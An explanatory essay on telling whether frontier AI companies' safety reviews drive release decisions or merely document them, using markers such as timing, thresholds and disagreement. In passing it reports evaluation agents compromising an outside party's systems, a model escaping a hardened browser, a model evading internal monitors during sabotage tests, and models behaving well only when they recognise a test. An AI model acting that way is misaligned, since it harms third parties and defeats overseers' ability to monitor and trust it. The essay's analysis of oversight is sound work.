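# How outsiders can tell whether an AI safety review shaped a release decision or only documented it

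## What are AI safety reviews, and what two purposes can they serve?

An AI safety review is the work a company does to find out whether a new AI model could cause serious harm, and whether the protections around it are good enough for release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, three of the leading developers, all run such reviews. They look mainly at whether a model could help with biological or chemical weapons, help with hacking, speed up AI research itself, or escape human control. Staff and outside specialists test the model with exams and simulated attacks, and try to trick it into misbehaving. The results are written up, and someone senior decides whether to release the model.

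Outsiders see little of a safety review beyond a document that the company writes and usually publishes on launch day. A company can review a model without publishing that document. In April 2025, Google's model Gemini 2.5 Pro was on the market without a model card, the safety document Google normally publishes. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company had tested the model before release and that the card was "forthcoming", but a week later there was still no card. A company can also publish a long document about a review that could not have affected anything.

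### From first test to launch day

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026, is a good example of how a review runs because it has a fuller public record than most models.

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. In each area, OpenAI sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. These are levels of a dangerous ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards or take some other action. A model would reach Critical in cybersecurity, for example, if it could find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help.

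Under the framework, staff first run automated tests, having chosen in advance a score on each that counts as a warning sign. They compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of OpenAI leaders. The committee decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, or asks for slower and more expensive evidence, such as laboratory studies or tests by outside experts. If the model has crossed a threshold, the committee also needs a Safeguards Report, which covers measures that reduce the model's risk, such as filters, access limits and protection of the model's files. This report lists the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguard against each, the evidence that it works, and the remaining risk. The committee can then recommend release, ask for more testing, or conclude that the safeguards fall short and propose changes.

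OpenAI's committee advises the chief executive, who makes the decision or designates someone else to make it. Either can act without the committee's participation, though the board can reverse the decision. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the committee's members. Much therefore depends on how seriously one executive takes the committee's advice, and outsiders cannot tell that from the rules.

On August 7, OpenAI concluded that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level in hacking. It responded by extending its automatic monitoring to every use of Astra that involved tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains this response and estimates that monitoring takes about a fifth as much computing power as the activity being monitored. The company was already worried by August 7 because agents running one of its hacking evaluations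 had compromised an outside party's systems, in what it calls the Hugging Face incident, and it had paused some training for two weeks to tighten security.

In a later expert-led trial, described in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026), Astra broke out of a hardened web browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI now rated the model Critical. It had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, which it also tested. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of trick requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that the remaining risk was low enough for release, but at first limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

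OpenAI released the model two days later, along with its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A system card is a document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, safety tests and safeguards, usually for one release. Google calls its version a model card, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists one for Gemini 4 Argon, which the company last updated in October 2026. The Astra card covers much more than hacking, and some of its evidence involved outsiders. For instance, SecureBio supplied 322 virology questions, and the testing firm Gray Swan worked with OpenAI on attacks that hide malicious instructions in outside content.

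OpenAI's staff used Astra as a coding agent before customers did. This is internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company, often before or without public release. According to the card, the company introduced alignment tests (checks on whether the model behaves as its makers intend) that could block internal use, and then a period of restricted access before wider availability. Internal use therefore needs its own decision, and a review done before the public launch can still be too late to inform it.

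Neither of the two posts that preceded the launch mentions the Safety Advisory Group or what it recommended. OpenAI writes "we believe" and "we have concluded", or words to that effect, and the reader knows the official procedure and the outcome but has to guess what the group and the executive said to each other.

### How Anthropic and Google DeepMind differ

Besides system cards, Anthropic publishes risk reports, which are not tied to any one release. In them it argues how large the risks of its models are. Under the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a new report is due every three to six months. Subject experts draft it, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, then approve the report and decide on any deployment plans that follow. The board and the Long-Term Benefit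 Trust, an independent body with a say in who sits on the board, receive the report and the internal criticism, but normally hear about the decision after it is made. They must explicitly approve a decision to go ahead only when it rests heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose much of the risk anyway.

Titles do not reliably show which document is which. For example, the change log of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 refers to a "Sabotage Risk Report" that covers only that model.

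Google DeepMind tells outsiders less about who decides. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires "the appropriate governance function" to find the remaining risk acceptable before the public release of a model that has reached one of the company's thresholds. For some risks, this requirement also covers sensitive internal uses, such as automating AI research. For the higher thresholds, the governance function also considers a safety case, a structured argument that the company has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level. The company does not explain whether the governance function is a committee, an executive or a chain of sign-offs.

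These people rarely face a plain yes-or-no decision. Anthropic released one recent model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1, for general use, has safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model with looser safeguards, and only vetted people and organisations get direct access to it. A review could have changed how the two forms differ even if nobody proposed cancelling the model.

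### Reviews that can change a decision and reviews that cannot

A decision-driving review is a safety review with at least one possible finding that would have changed what the company did, whether by leading it to refuse or delay the release, add safeguards or narrow access. A record-building review serves to show that a review took place, and its findings could not have changed the decision.

Both definitions depend on what would have happened if the tests had come out differently, which makes them hard to apply. Two companies could test near-identical models with the same methods, get the same reassuring results, and publish the same 200-page card. The first company's chief executive would have delayed the launch over a bad hacking result, while the second company had a fixed launch date and would only have added a paragraph of caveats to its card. Only the first company ran a decision-driving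 review, but both cards are accurate, and readers couldn't tell from them which company that was.

A system card's length, candour and accuracy don't show whether the safety review shaped the release decision. The card for Claude Fable 5 ran to 319 pages, but a company can write that much about a decision it has already made. In the Astra card, OpenAI admits that the new model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, and that under test conditions it could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when told to attempt sabotage. That is a frank admission to publish at launch, but it doesn't show how much worse the result would have had to be for OpenAI to hold the model back. On September 22, OpenAI corrected some of Astra's scores on a health benchmark after finding a faulty set-up. The correction made the card more accurate, but it came nineteen days after the release, too late to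 affect the decision.

A review that only documents a release decision can still be accurate. If a model is harmless, reviewers will still find it harmless even if nobody would have heeded their objections, and a customer who relies on that finding will not be harmed. The tests may be excellent, and engineers may learn something from them that improves the next model.

A review can be decision-driving even if it changes nothing, as the biology part of the Astra review shows. OpenAI ran four current tests for the Critical level, and the model stayed under the warning score on all of them. The company kept its existing High-level safeguards, so the review led to no visible change. But if a model reaches the Critical level in biology, the 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards for that level. If OpenAI would have followed that rule, this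 part of the review was decision-driving, and nothing changed because the results were good.

The hacking part is easier to judge because a finding on August 7 was followed by a new monitoring rule, a delay and limits on access. By OpenAI's account, the review drove those decisions. But OpenAI is describing its own review, and the Hugging Face incident offers another possible explanation. OpenAI's agents had just compromised someone else's systems, so it would probably have tightened its security whatever its tests of Astra showed.

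Most real reviews likely serve both purposes at once. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists regulatory compliance, assurance and internal decision-making among the purposes of risk management, and the same test results can serve all three. A company can keep a careful record for its lawyers and still listen to its testers. A review is record-building only if it could never have produced anything but the record.

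### Why companies want a record, and why readers should care

One motive is legal, since California and the European Union now impose publication duties on large developers. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices correspond to those requirements, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. Anthropic also addresses statutory definitions in separate compliance documents. Another motive is to prepare for lawsuits. If a model contributes to a disaster, the developer will want to show a court that it took care, and dated tests with a signed assessment would be the obvious evidence.

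The readers of system cards also include business customers seeking assurance, along with policymakers, researchers and journalists, according to Samadi (2026) in *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability*. The developer's reputation matters to all of these readers, and to investors. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 just over a week after filing confidentially to sell shares to the public, having earlier judged models of that class too dangerous for general release. Within hours of the release, a single paragraph of the system card set off a backlash among researchers, developers and policy experts.

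A company that uses its reviews to make release decisions would have all of these motives too, so a motive for keeping a record is poor evidence that a review only documented the decision.

Whether a review drives decisions or only builds a record hardly matters to someone who just wants to know how well a model resists trick requests, since either kind can supply that number if the testers did honest work. It matters a great deal to anyone who uses the card to predict how the company will behave next time. When the results are reassuring, both kinds of developer can release the model, so the release doesn't show which kind a company is. When a more dangerous model comes along, a developer whose reviews drive decisions may delay it or restrict access to part of it, while one whose reviews only build a record will release it with a longer card. A regulator that accepts companies' own reviews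 in place of outside inspection takes the risk that those reviews only build a record.

The published text often gives that regulator little to go on. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, a study of cards from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, describes how a reader can end up with a summary of the company's judgement and only a partial trail back to the decision. An outsider has to work from markers instead, features of a review that are open to view and more common in one kind of review than in the other. Five are worth checking:

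- A review that the company finished before it committed to the release could still have changed the plan, whereas one that it finished afterwards could not.
- Risk thresholds that the company fixed before it saw the results are harder to bend around a model it already wants to ship.
- Recorded disagreement, with an answer to each objection, suggests that reviewers were free to object and that somebody had to deal with what they said.
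- A company whose reviews sometimes end in refusal, delay or restriction has shown that such an ending is possible.
- Heavy reuse of text from earlier documents may mean that nobody looked at the new model afresh.

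## Why would the two kinds of review leave different traces?

Outsiders can use the five markers to tell the two kinds of review apart only if companies that want help with a decision run their reviews differently from companies that want a record. There is good reason to expect this. A review that informs a decision must be able to produce bad news, and must do so while the company can still act on it, but a review done only for the record doesn't have to meet either condition. Decision theorists can quantify the difference using what they call the value of information.

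### What a test is worth to a decision

The value of information is how much better a decision-maker expects to do by seeing a test result before choosing:

V = E_s[max_a E(U | a, s)] − max_a E(U | a)

Here a is an action, such as releasing a model or holding it back, and s (for "signal") is the test result. U is utility, a score for how good or bad the outcome is. E is expected value, an average weighted by probability, so E(U | a, s) is the average score from taking action a after seeing result s. The term max_a means choosing the action with the highest average score, and E_s averages over all possible test results, because nobody knows the result beforehand. The part after the minus sign is the best average score the company can get without the test, and V is the difference.

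Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model is dangerous. Releasing a safe model scores +10, releasing a dangerous one scores −50, and holding a model back scores 0. The company has a test that catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would be dangerous and 900 would be safe.

If the company releases all of them untested, it gains 9,000 from the safe models and loses 5,000 on the dangerous ones. The average gain is 4 per model, which is better than releasing none. The test would flag 80 of the dangerous models and 90 of the safe ones. If the company releases only the 830 that pass, it gains 8,100 from the safe ones and loses 1,000 on the 20 dangerous ones the test missed. The average over all thousand is then 7.1, so the test adds 3.1 per model.

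A company that releases the model whatever the result again gets 4, so the test is worth nothing to its decision. The test is just as accurate, and an honest write-up would contain the same figures. The company may still pay for it, since the record could help in court or reassure a large customer. If the record is worth 1, the test is worth buying at any price below 1.

The test's value of 3.1 comes entirely from the 170 models it flags, so a company that wants help with its decision wants those flags. For a company that will release anyway, a flag is a liability because it leaves a record that the company knew about the risk. That company would do better with a gentler test. One that catches only 20% of dangerous models and flags 1% of safe ones would produce 29 flags per thousand models instead of 170. It would be worth only 0.91 to a company that acted on the results, but it would give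 a clean record 97% of the time.

A test can also be useless to a company that sincerely means to act on it. With these scores, release is the better choice as long as the chance of danger is below one in six. A flag raises that chance from 10% to 47%, so the company should hold back. But if the company had believed at the start that the chance was 2%, a flag would raise it only to 14%, and release would still be the better choice. The managers may be right about the 2%, but their review is still record-building because neither test result would change their decision.

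The harm from a dangerous model may also fall mostly on other people. Suppose a dangerous release does 50 of harm to the world but only 10 to the company. Across the 170 flagged models, the company would then gain 900 from the safe ones and lose 800 on the dangerous ones, so it would be in its interest to release them all. A test worth 3.1 to the public is then worth nothing to the company, and a regulator would have to change what the company loses from a dangerous release before the results could affect its decision.

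A review's timing also affects whether it can stop a release. Holding back a model scores 0 early on, but it scores lower once the company has announced a date and signed up customers. Releasing a flagged model scores −18.2 on average. If cancelling at the last minute scores −20, the company will go ahead with the release, even though the same review result a month earlier would have stopped it.

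All these numbers are invented, and real companies have more than two options. They can also restrict access or add filters, as the companies in the previous section did. If a restricted release scored 4 with a safe model and −2 with a dangerous one, the company would choose it after a flag, and the value of the original test would rise slightly, to 3.3.

### People reason differently once they have committed themselves

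Reviewers can differ in how much evidence they require before raising a flag, which the arithmetic does not account for. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, imagine three intelligence analysts who are equally good at telling countries that are spreading nuclear weapons from countries that are not. The analysts still make different errors, because each accepts a different number of false alarms to avoid one miss. That number depends partly on what they expect to be held accountable for. A safety tester who expects trouble for delaying a launch will presumably want more evidence before raising a flag than one who expects trouble for missing a danger.

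Psychologists have spent decades studying accountability, which they define as the expectation of having to justify oneself. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews when accountability weakens people's biases, when it has no effect, and when it makes them worse. Philip Tetlock later told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. Accountability helps only when people expect to answer to an audience that they respect and whose views they do not know, and when they feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done.

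*Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) reports an experiment that shows how much these conditions matter. The experimenters asked 325 people for their views on affirmative action, university tuition, a freeze on nuclear weapons and the death penalty. Some participants wrote down their thoughts before marking their position on rating scales, and the others wrote them down afterwards. The experimenters told some participants that their answers were confidential and others that they would have to justify their opinions to another participant in a taped discussion. They described this partner as a liberal or a conservative, or gave no information about the partner's views.

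Trained scorers then rated the written thoughts for complexity on a scale from 1 to 7. A person who called the death penalty barbaric and left it there scored 1. Someone who was torn between disgust at the crime and fear of executing an innocent person scored 3. Higher scores required the writer to connect the considerations as well as list them. The averages were:

| Who the participants expected to answer to | Wrote thoughts before taking a position | Wrote thoughts after taking a position |
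|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone whose views they did not know | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

The most complex thinking came from people who had not yet taken a position and did not know what their audience wanted to hear. They seem to have anticipated objections and looked for weaknesses in their own views. Once people had taken a position, expecting the same discussion made their thinking simpler, and they mostly collected reasons why they were right. Taking a position did not lower the scores of people who answered to nobody, so the harm came from having to defend a position already taken.

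Staff who write up a safety review after the chief executive has chosen a launch date have to justify that decision to customers, journalists and regulators. A tester who reports to an internal committee before anyone has decided is better placed to assess the risks impartially, provided the tester does not know what the committee hopes to hear.

An AI company's testers will often know whether their managers want to release the new model. In the experiment, participants who knew their audience's politics and had time to think first shifted their stated opinions to match. On a seven-point scale where higher meant more liberal, participants who were accountable to nobody averaged 4.80, those who expected a liberal partner averaged 5.48, and those who expected a conservative partner averaged 4.36.

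I wouldn't be right to lean on these numbers too heavily.

 

The gaps are about half a point on a seven-point scale, the commitment was a mark on a questionnaire, and complex thinking isn't the same as correct thinking. The workplace evidence points the same way, though. In *Do the Right Thing*, professional staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could push them to stress information that the people they answered to would find acceptable, rather than the most accurate information. Tetlock and colleagues also recount an experiment by Fox and Staw in which decision-makers had to answer to a sceptical board. Those with the least job security were the most likely to put more money into a failing policy.

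Regulators might try to avoid all this by judging companies on whether they follow a good procedure. Tetlock and Mellers give the argument for this approach, that it's unfair to punish careful analysts for bad luck. They also report the worry that procedure can become ritual, a "Potemkin-village" front that deflects awkward questions while staff spend their effort on looking rigorous. AI safety reviews are especially vulnerable to this because the disasters they are meant to prevent are rare. A long run without a disaster is therefore weak evidence of whether the reviews were good, and procedure is most of what anyone can inspect.

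### Tests that reassure whatever the facts are

A company can act on every test result and still learn nothing if the test is bad enough. In *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, Rae and Alexander (2017) use the term "probative blindness" for safety activities that provide assurance even when it is unwarranted. They see it both when investigators look back at accidents and in everyday safety work. At the extreme, the activity would have produced a reassuring result whether or not the system was safe, so it cannot give anyone a reason to change their belief about safety.

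The earlier example shows how this could happen. Suppose the test really flags only 10% of dangerous models, the same share as safe ones, but the company still believes it catches 80% of the dangerous ones. A pass then leaves the chance of danger at 10%, but the company thinks it has fallen to 2.4%. The real risk is about four times what the company believes, and its estimate would have been more accurate without the test. An AI model that recognises a test and behaves well during it could produce this kind of error.

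The British Ajax armoured vehicle programme is a recent case that comes close. *When complicated governance meets complex reality* (2026) traces several failures in the programme, including that assurance was disconnected from its context, feedback was suppressed, and what people knew from experience was sidelined. Together these failures can prevent a safety process from detecting problems. If tests leave out the conditions in which crews will use a vehicle, and the crews' complaints do not reach the people who sign the certificates, each new certificate increases confidence in the vehicle without providing any new information about its safety.

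A review can end up only documenting a decision without anyone intending it. *Safety work versus the safety of work* (Rae and Provan, 2019) argues that the activities organisations carry out in the name of safety are primarily a performance, and that preventing injury is only part of their purpose. *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* (Provan, Rae and Dekker, 2019) studied safety professionals at work and found that they often could not state an objective for their tasks, and that line managers' objectives took priority over their advice. If AI companies are similar, some reviewers who are only building a record will sincerely believe they are shaping the release decision.

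### Plans that exist to reassure

The sociologist Lee Clarke found a more visible version of the problem in Alaska. In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Prince William Sound and spilled nearly 11 million gallons of oil. Alyeska, a company that represented the seven oil companies behind the Alaska pipeline, was responsible for the immediate response. Clarke's *Organizational Foresight and the Exxon Oil Spill* describes Alyeska's 248-page contingency plan, perhaps two-thirds of which was maps and lists of equipment.

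State regulators had insisted that the plan cover a spill of 8.4 million gallons. Alyeska gave this scenario two pages and, near the start, called such a spill "highly unlikely." In the scenario, the waves stay below two feet and the wind blows at five knots. Every message gets through, and every agency does its part on time. Crews recover half of the oil at sea, and only about 5% stays in the environment.

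On the day of the real spill, only 4,000 gallons of dispersant were on hand, and an effective response needed nearly 500,000. The barge that was supposed to carry floating barriers to the ship had been unloaded, and reloading it took ten hours. By the third day, winds of 70 miles an hour had made it unsafe for boats or aircraft to approach. Moving faster while the water was calm would not have supplied the missing 99% of the dispersant. That is hard to reconcile with the view, held by some people, that the plan was basically sound and the companies had simply been too slow.

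Clarke calls such plans "fantasy documents". In *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf*, he explains that planners got their optimistic figures by taking assumptions that worked for small spills in fairly enclosed water and applying them to a huge spill with little change. In his book *Mission Improbable*, he argues that these plans have no chance of succeeding but still serve as symbols of control, order and stability.

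Clarke thinks greed is only part of the explanation, since the regulators had approved the plan too. He puts more weight on what he calls the disqualification heuristic, organisations' habit of filtering out bad information and dwelling on the good. In Alaska, the good information was twelve years without a catastrophe. When a Coast Guard vice-admiral heard about the spill, he said, "That's impossible", because he believed the system was perfect.

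Guillén's (2001) review of Clarke's book picks out the US Postal Service's plan for nuclear war, which laid out who would replace whom in the chain of command. Members of Congress asked who would be left to write letters. Guillén also criticizes Clarke for wavering over whether fantasy documents do nothing or make things more dangerous. Guillén suspects that they increase the danger, because people who believe they have a working plan become less vigilant. Alyeska fits that suspicion, since by the early 1980s it had grown confident enough to cut back its dedicated spill team.

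Hindsight can distort this comparison, because any plan looks foolish after it fails, and Clarke himself discusses disasters where realistic planning helped. Also, most of a system card reports tests that somebody has run, whereas Alyeska's oil-spill plan described an emergency that had not happened. The closest parallel to that plan is a company's claim that its safeguards will hold against determined attackers after release. As Clarke did with the oil plan, a reader can ask whether the company ever considered conditions in which the safeguards would fail.

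### What each marker should look like

These arguments give a prediction for each of the five markers:

| Marker | If the review drives the decision | If the review builds a record | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | The main results arrive before the company commits to a launch, or a late bad result moves the date | Results need only be ready for publication, and important tests may finish after the commitment | Bad news cannot change a decision once backing out costs more than going ahead |
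| Thresholds | The company writes down in advance which result would lead to which action | The company leaves the thresholds vague, or settles what they mean after seeing the scores | A company that will release anyway wants to avoid a clear flag |
| Disagreement | Reviewers raise specific objections, and someone answers them or changes the plan | The arguments all point towards release, or objections appear without an answer | People look for flaws before they commit and defend themselves afterwards |
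| Conclusions against release | Some reviews end in refusal, delay or restriction | Every review ends in release on the terms the company had already planned | The value of a test comes from the results that change the action |
| Reused text | Descriptions of methods recur, but the findings and the reasoning fit the new model | The reasoning and the conclusions recur as well, even where the model has changed | Old wording can still reassure readers, but it cannot report anything new |

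Some of these predictions are firmer than others. The one about conclusions against release follows almost directly from the definition of a decision-driving review, although a company with a run of safe models could go a long time without such a conclusion. In the worked example, 83 of every 100 reviews would end with a pass even at a company that always obeyed the test. The prediction about disagreement rests on laboratory experiments with much lower stakes, and a company's lawyers may remove objections before outsiders see them. The prediction about reused text is probably the weakest of the five, because a company that wants to compare models should keep its methods the same and has no reason to reword the description each time.

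A company might also finish its tests in time, argue fiercely about them, and then publish a bland card three weeks late. Each marker can therefore only change the odds that the review shaped the decision. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, can combine the markers.

### A safety case with no stated decision

Even specialists with months to work can fail to find out what a review was for. Google DeepMind argued in a published safety case that Gemini 2.5 Pro was not capable of causing severe harm through scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Six outside reviewers then spent about a day a week on the safety case for three months. They also read the company's Frontier Safety Framework and the model card, which had been missing when the model first went on the market.

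*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that it was "unclear" whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case in its decision to deploy Gemini 2.5 or had meant it only as exploratory research. The reviewers had limited contact with the company, so people there may know the answer. The paper recommends that future reviewers ask for an explicit description of a safety case's purpose and the decisions it is supposed to support.

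## Was the review finished before the decision to release?

Even when a company does not explain what a review was for, outsiders can try to work out when it happened. A review that finished after the company had committed to a release was probably too late to stop it, however good the tests were. But there is rarely public evidence of such commitments, and most outside criticism has relied on the date of the system card, which is a poor substitute.

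### Five dates

A release involves five dates that are easy to confuse: when the tests finished, when someone decided to release the model, when staff first used it, when the public got it, and when the company published its safety document. Whether the review could have influenced the decision depends mainly on the first two, but journalists and campaigners mostly compare the last two because they are easy to find.

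| Order of events | What the review could still change |
|---|---|
| Tests finish, the company decides, the model goes out | Anything, including whether to release at all |
| The company decides, tests finish, the model goes out | Safeguards and access, and the release itself if backing out is still affordable |
| The model goes out, tests finish | Only later steps, such as wider access or a withdrawal |
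| Staff start using the model, tests finish, the model goes out | The public release, but not the risks that internal use has already created |
| Tests finish on one version, a different version goes out | As much as in the first row if the two versions behave alike, and perhaps nothing if they don't |

None of these rows includes the card's publication date. A card published on launch day shows that the company had written up its results by then, but the chief executive may have decided to launch a month earlier. If the card comes out three weeks late, the tests may still have finished in good time, and the chief executive may have read the results closely. But a late card leaves customers to decide whether to use the model without seeing the evidence, and staff who write it after the launch already have a decision to defend.

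Safety tests finish at different times. Companies test several versions of a model during training and often repeat the most important tests on the last one, so a test that ends the night before launch may only confirm results known months earlier. Outsiders therefore need to know when the person deciding on the release received the results that could have stopped it.

Outsiders can reconstruct much of the sequence for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI concluded on August 7, 2026 that the model might have reached the Critical level in hacking, so it had at least one alarming result almost four weeks before launch. On September 1, OpenAI announced that it planned to make Astra available soon and promised more test results in the system card at launch, so it had publicly committed itself before anyone outside could read the card. According to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra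 debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations got the model first, on September 3, and ChatGPT's paying customers and outside developers were due to get it "in the coming days".

The release decision is harder to date. It probably came before September 1, since companies seldom announce a launch before approving it. But the release was staged, so there was more than one decision, and a bad finding on September 4 could still have kept the model from most customers.

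### How to date each step

The release date is the easiest date to find, because it appears in the company's announcement, its notes for developers and press coverage. But what counts as a release can be unclear. Google called Gemini 2.5 Pro a "preview" while offering it to the public, and a company that counts only the final version as a release can give itself several extra months to publish its safety review. The sensible date to use is the first day on which people outside the company could use the model for their own purposes.

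The date printed on a model card needs checking. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) is labelled "published/updated" August 1, 2025, which could mean either first publication or a later revision. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) has only a month on its cover, November 2025, and the model came out that same month, so the cover date doesn't show which came first. A change log settles such questions if the company keeps one, as OpenAI does for the card of its GPT-5.6 preview. Otherwise the best evidence is an archived copy from a service such as the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine. It proves that the page existed by the day it was archived, but the page could have gone up earlier unless the archive also has a record from before that day showing it wasn't there.

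Test dates are harder to find. Some cards name the version that staff tested, which an outsider can compare with the version on sale, and outside testers sometimes mention when they had access. Without either, an outsider can still treat a document's date as the latest possible date for every test it reports, which for a launch-day card is the day of release.

Outsiders usually learn of a model's first internal use from a remark in its card or from an accident. OpenAI compared Astra with its predecessor in a simulation built from more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent, and Astra was flagged about half as often for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. That result could only have informed the decision to let staff use Astra if the simulation came first.

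To tell when the decision was made, an outsider has to look for acts that would be hard to undo, such as announcing a launch date, signing contracts with customers, or sending invitations to an event. Leaks also help. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported on September 28 that OpenAI had dropped GPT-6.1 Astra because of problems that researchers found in internal testing. The company had been aiming for October but was still able to cancel, so a planned date is not always a commitment.

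### Launch dates that came first

In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests of GPT-4o into a single week to meet a launch date in May. According to one source, the company planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch. A member of the testing team said that the schedule had been tight but that the team had completed the tests. An OpenAI spokeswoman said that the company had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff.

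If both accounts are true, the tests finished after the decision but before the release, as in the second row of the table. A disastrous result might still have stopped GPT-4o, but a moderately worrying one would have had to justify moving a launch date and a party. Nobody could have worked out any of this from the system card, which OpenAI published that August, about three months after the launch.

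In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to assess its newest models, down from months. Testers had six months with GPT-4, and one recalled that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. For o3, which was then due out within days, some testers had less than a week. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation.

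A short testing period doesn't necessarily mean that testing came too late to affect the decision. A company that automates its tests can learn in an afternoon what used to take two weeks. Automation helps less with abilities that people find by experimenting with a model for two months. The length of the testing period is therefore weaker evidence than whether testing came before the decision, and it matters most when the tests depend on human ingenuity.

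### Late cards and missing cards

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card. In *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, Nolan and Kahn (2025) contrast the omission with promises Google made at the White House in 2023 and at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. At the White House, Google pledged to publish reports, including safety evaluations, for all major public releases more powerful than the existing state of the art. A Google DeepMind spokesperson said on April 2 that the company had carried out development tests and "assurance evaluations" before the release.

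Google published the six-page model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after releasing the model. In *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported two possible explanations from Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank. Google might not have finished its safety testing before the release, and might still not have finished. Or it might have finished and adopted a policy of withholding results until the model reached all its users. Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate" and promised a fuller report with the final version.

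The late card is consistent with both of Bankston's explanations, which imply opposite things about the review. Google's statement supports the second, but it places the tests only before the release, not before the decision to release. Even if the statement is entirely true, readers can't tell whether a bad result would have stopped the launch. The outside reviewers of Google's scheming safety case for this model later had the same problem.

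A longer report appeared in late June. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing the company of a breach of trust (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). The campaign group PauseAI published the letter and set out the case in *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*. Google DeepMind replied that it was meeting its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had checked Gemini 2.5.

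The letter's demands were better targeted than most of the criticism. The signatories wanted Google to define deployment as the point when the public can use a model, publish safety reports on a fixed schedule, and name the outside testers for each release along with the exact testing timelines. Those timelines would supply the testing dates that are usually missing, but nobody asked for the date of the release decision.

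OpenAI had a similar delay that year with Deep Research, a tool that browses the web and writes reports. It launched the tool on February 2, 2025 and published the card on February 25, when it extended access to more subscribers. OpenAI wrote in the card that it had completed safety testing and internal governance reviews before the first launch, and that it had done further testing on the risks of web browsing. The first launch covered only customers on the most expensive plan, so the further testing could at least have influenced the wider launch.

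OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and never published a safety report for it. OpenAI said the model was "not a frontier model" because the company's reasoning models beat it on many benchmarks. Yet OpenAI advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, which had received a safety assessment. OpenAI's argument is reasonable if a stronger model has already passed the same tests, since a weaker one is then unlikely to be more dangerous. But models can be better in one area and worse in another, and without a report, outsiders could not check whether GPT-4.1 had crossed a threshold that GPT-4o had stayed below.

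Chinese developers publish much less. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. The researchers could match a published safety result to a specific model in only 31 cases, so outsiders can check the timing for very few of these releases. Only nine of the 31 results were out by launch day. The researchers found no safety disclosure at all for 813 releases. Many of the 857 were presumably minor variants for which an American company might not have written a card either, and the firms may have tested in private.

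### A card for a different model

By 2026, the American companies more often had a card ready on release day, and the disputes were now about whether the card described the model people were using.

On March 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro, with a system card only for Thinking. Mahajan and a co-author (2026), in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, pointed out that Pro was the stronger model and probably the best system in the world for several kinds of risky work. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 83.3% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, against 77.1% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 68.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. They had found the problem by accident, after spending $6,000 to run a biology benchmark on the earlier GPT-5.2 Pro instead of the cheaper Thinking version they had meant to use. The score was surprisingly high, and they could find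 no published safety results to compare it with.

They later added a correction saying that Pro is probably the same underlying model with extra machinery that runs several attempts at a problem and picks the best one, and that OpenAI had not published cards for its Pro versions since at least o3-pro in 2025. On this view, the tests of GPT-5.4 Thinking also covered Pro, because a model that is safe inside any software a customer wraps around it would also be safe inside OpenAI's own wrapper.

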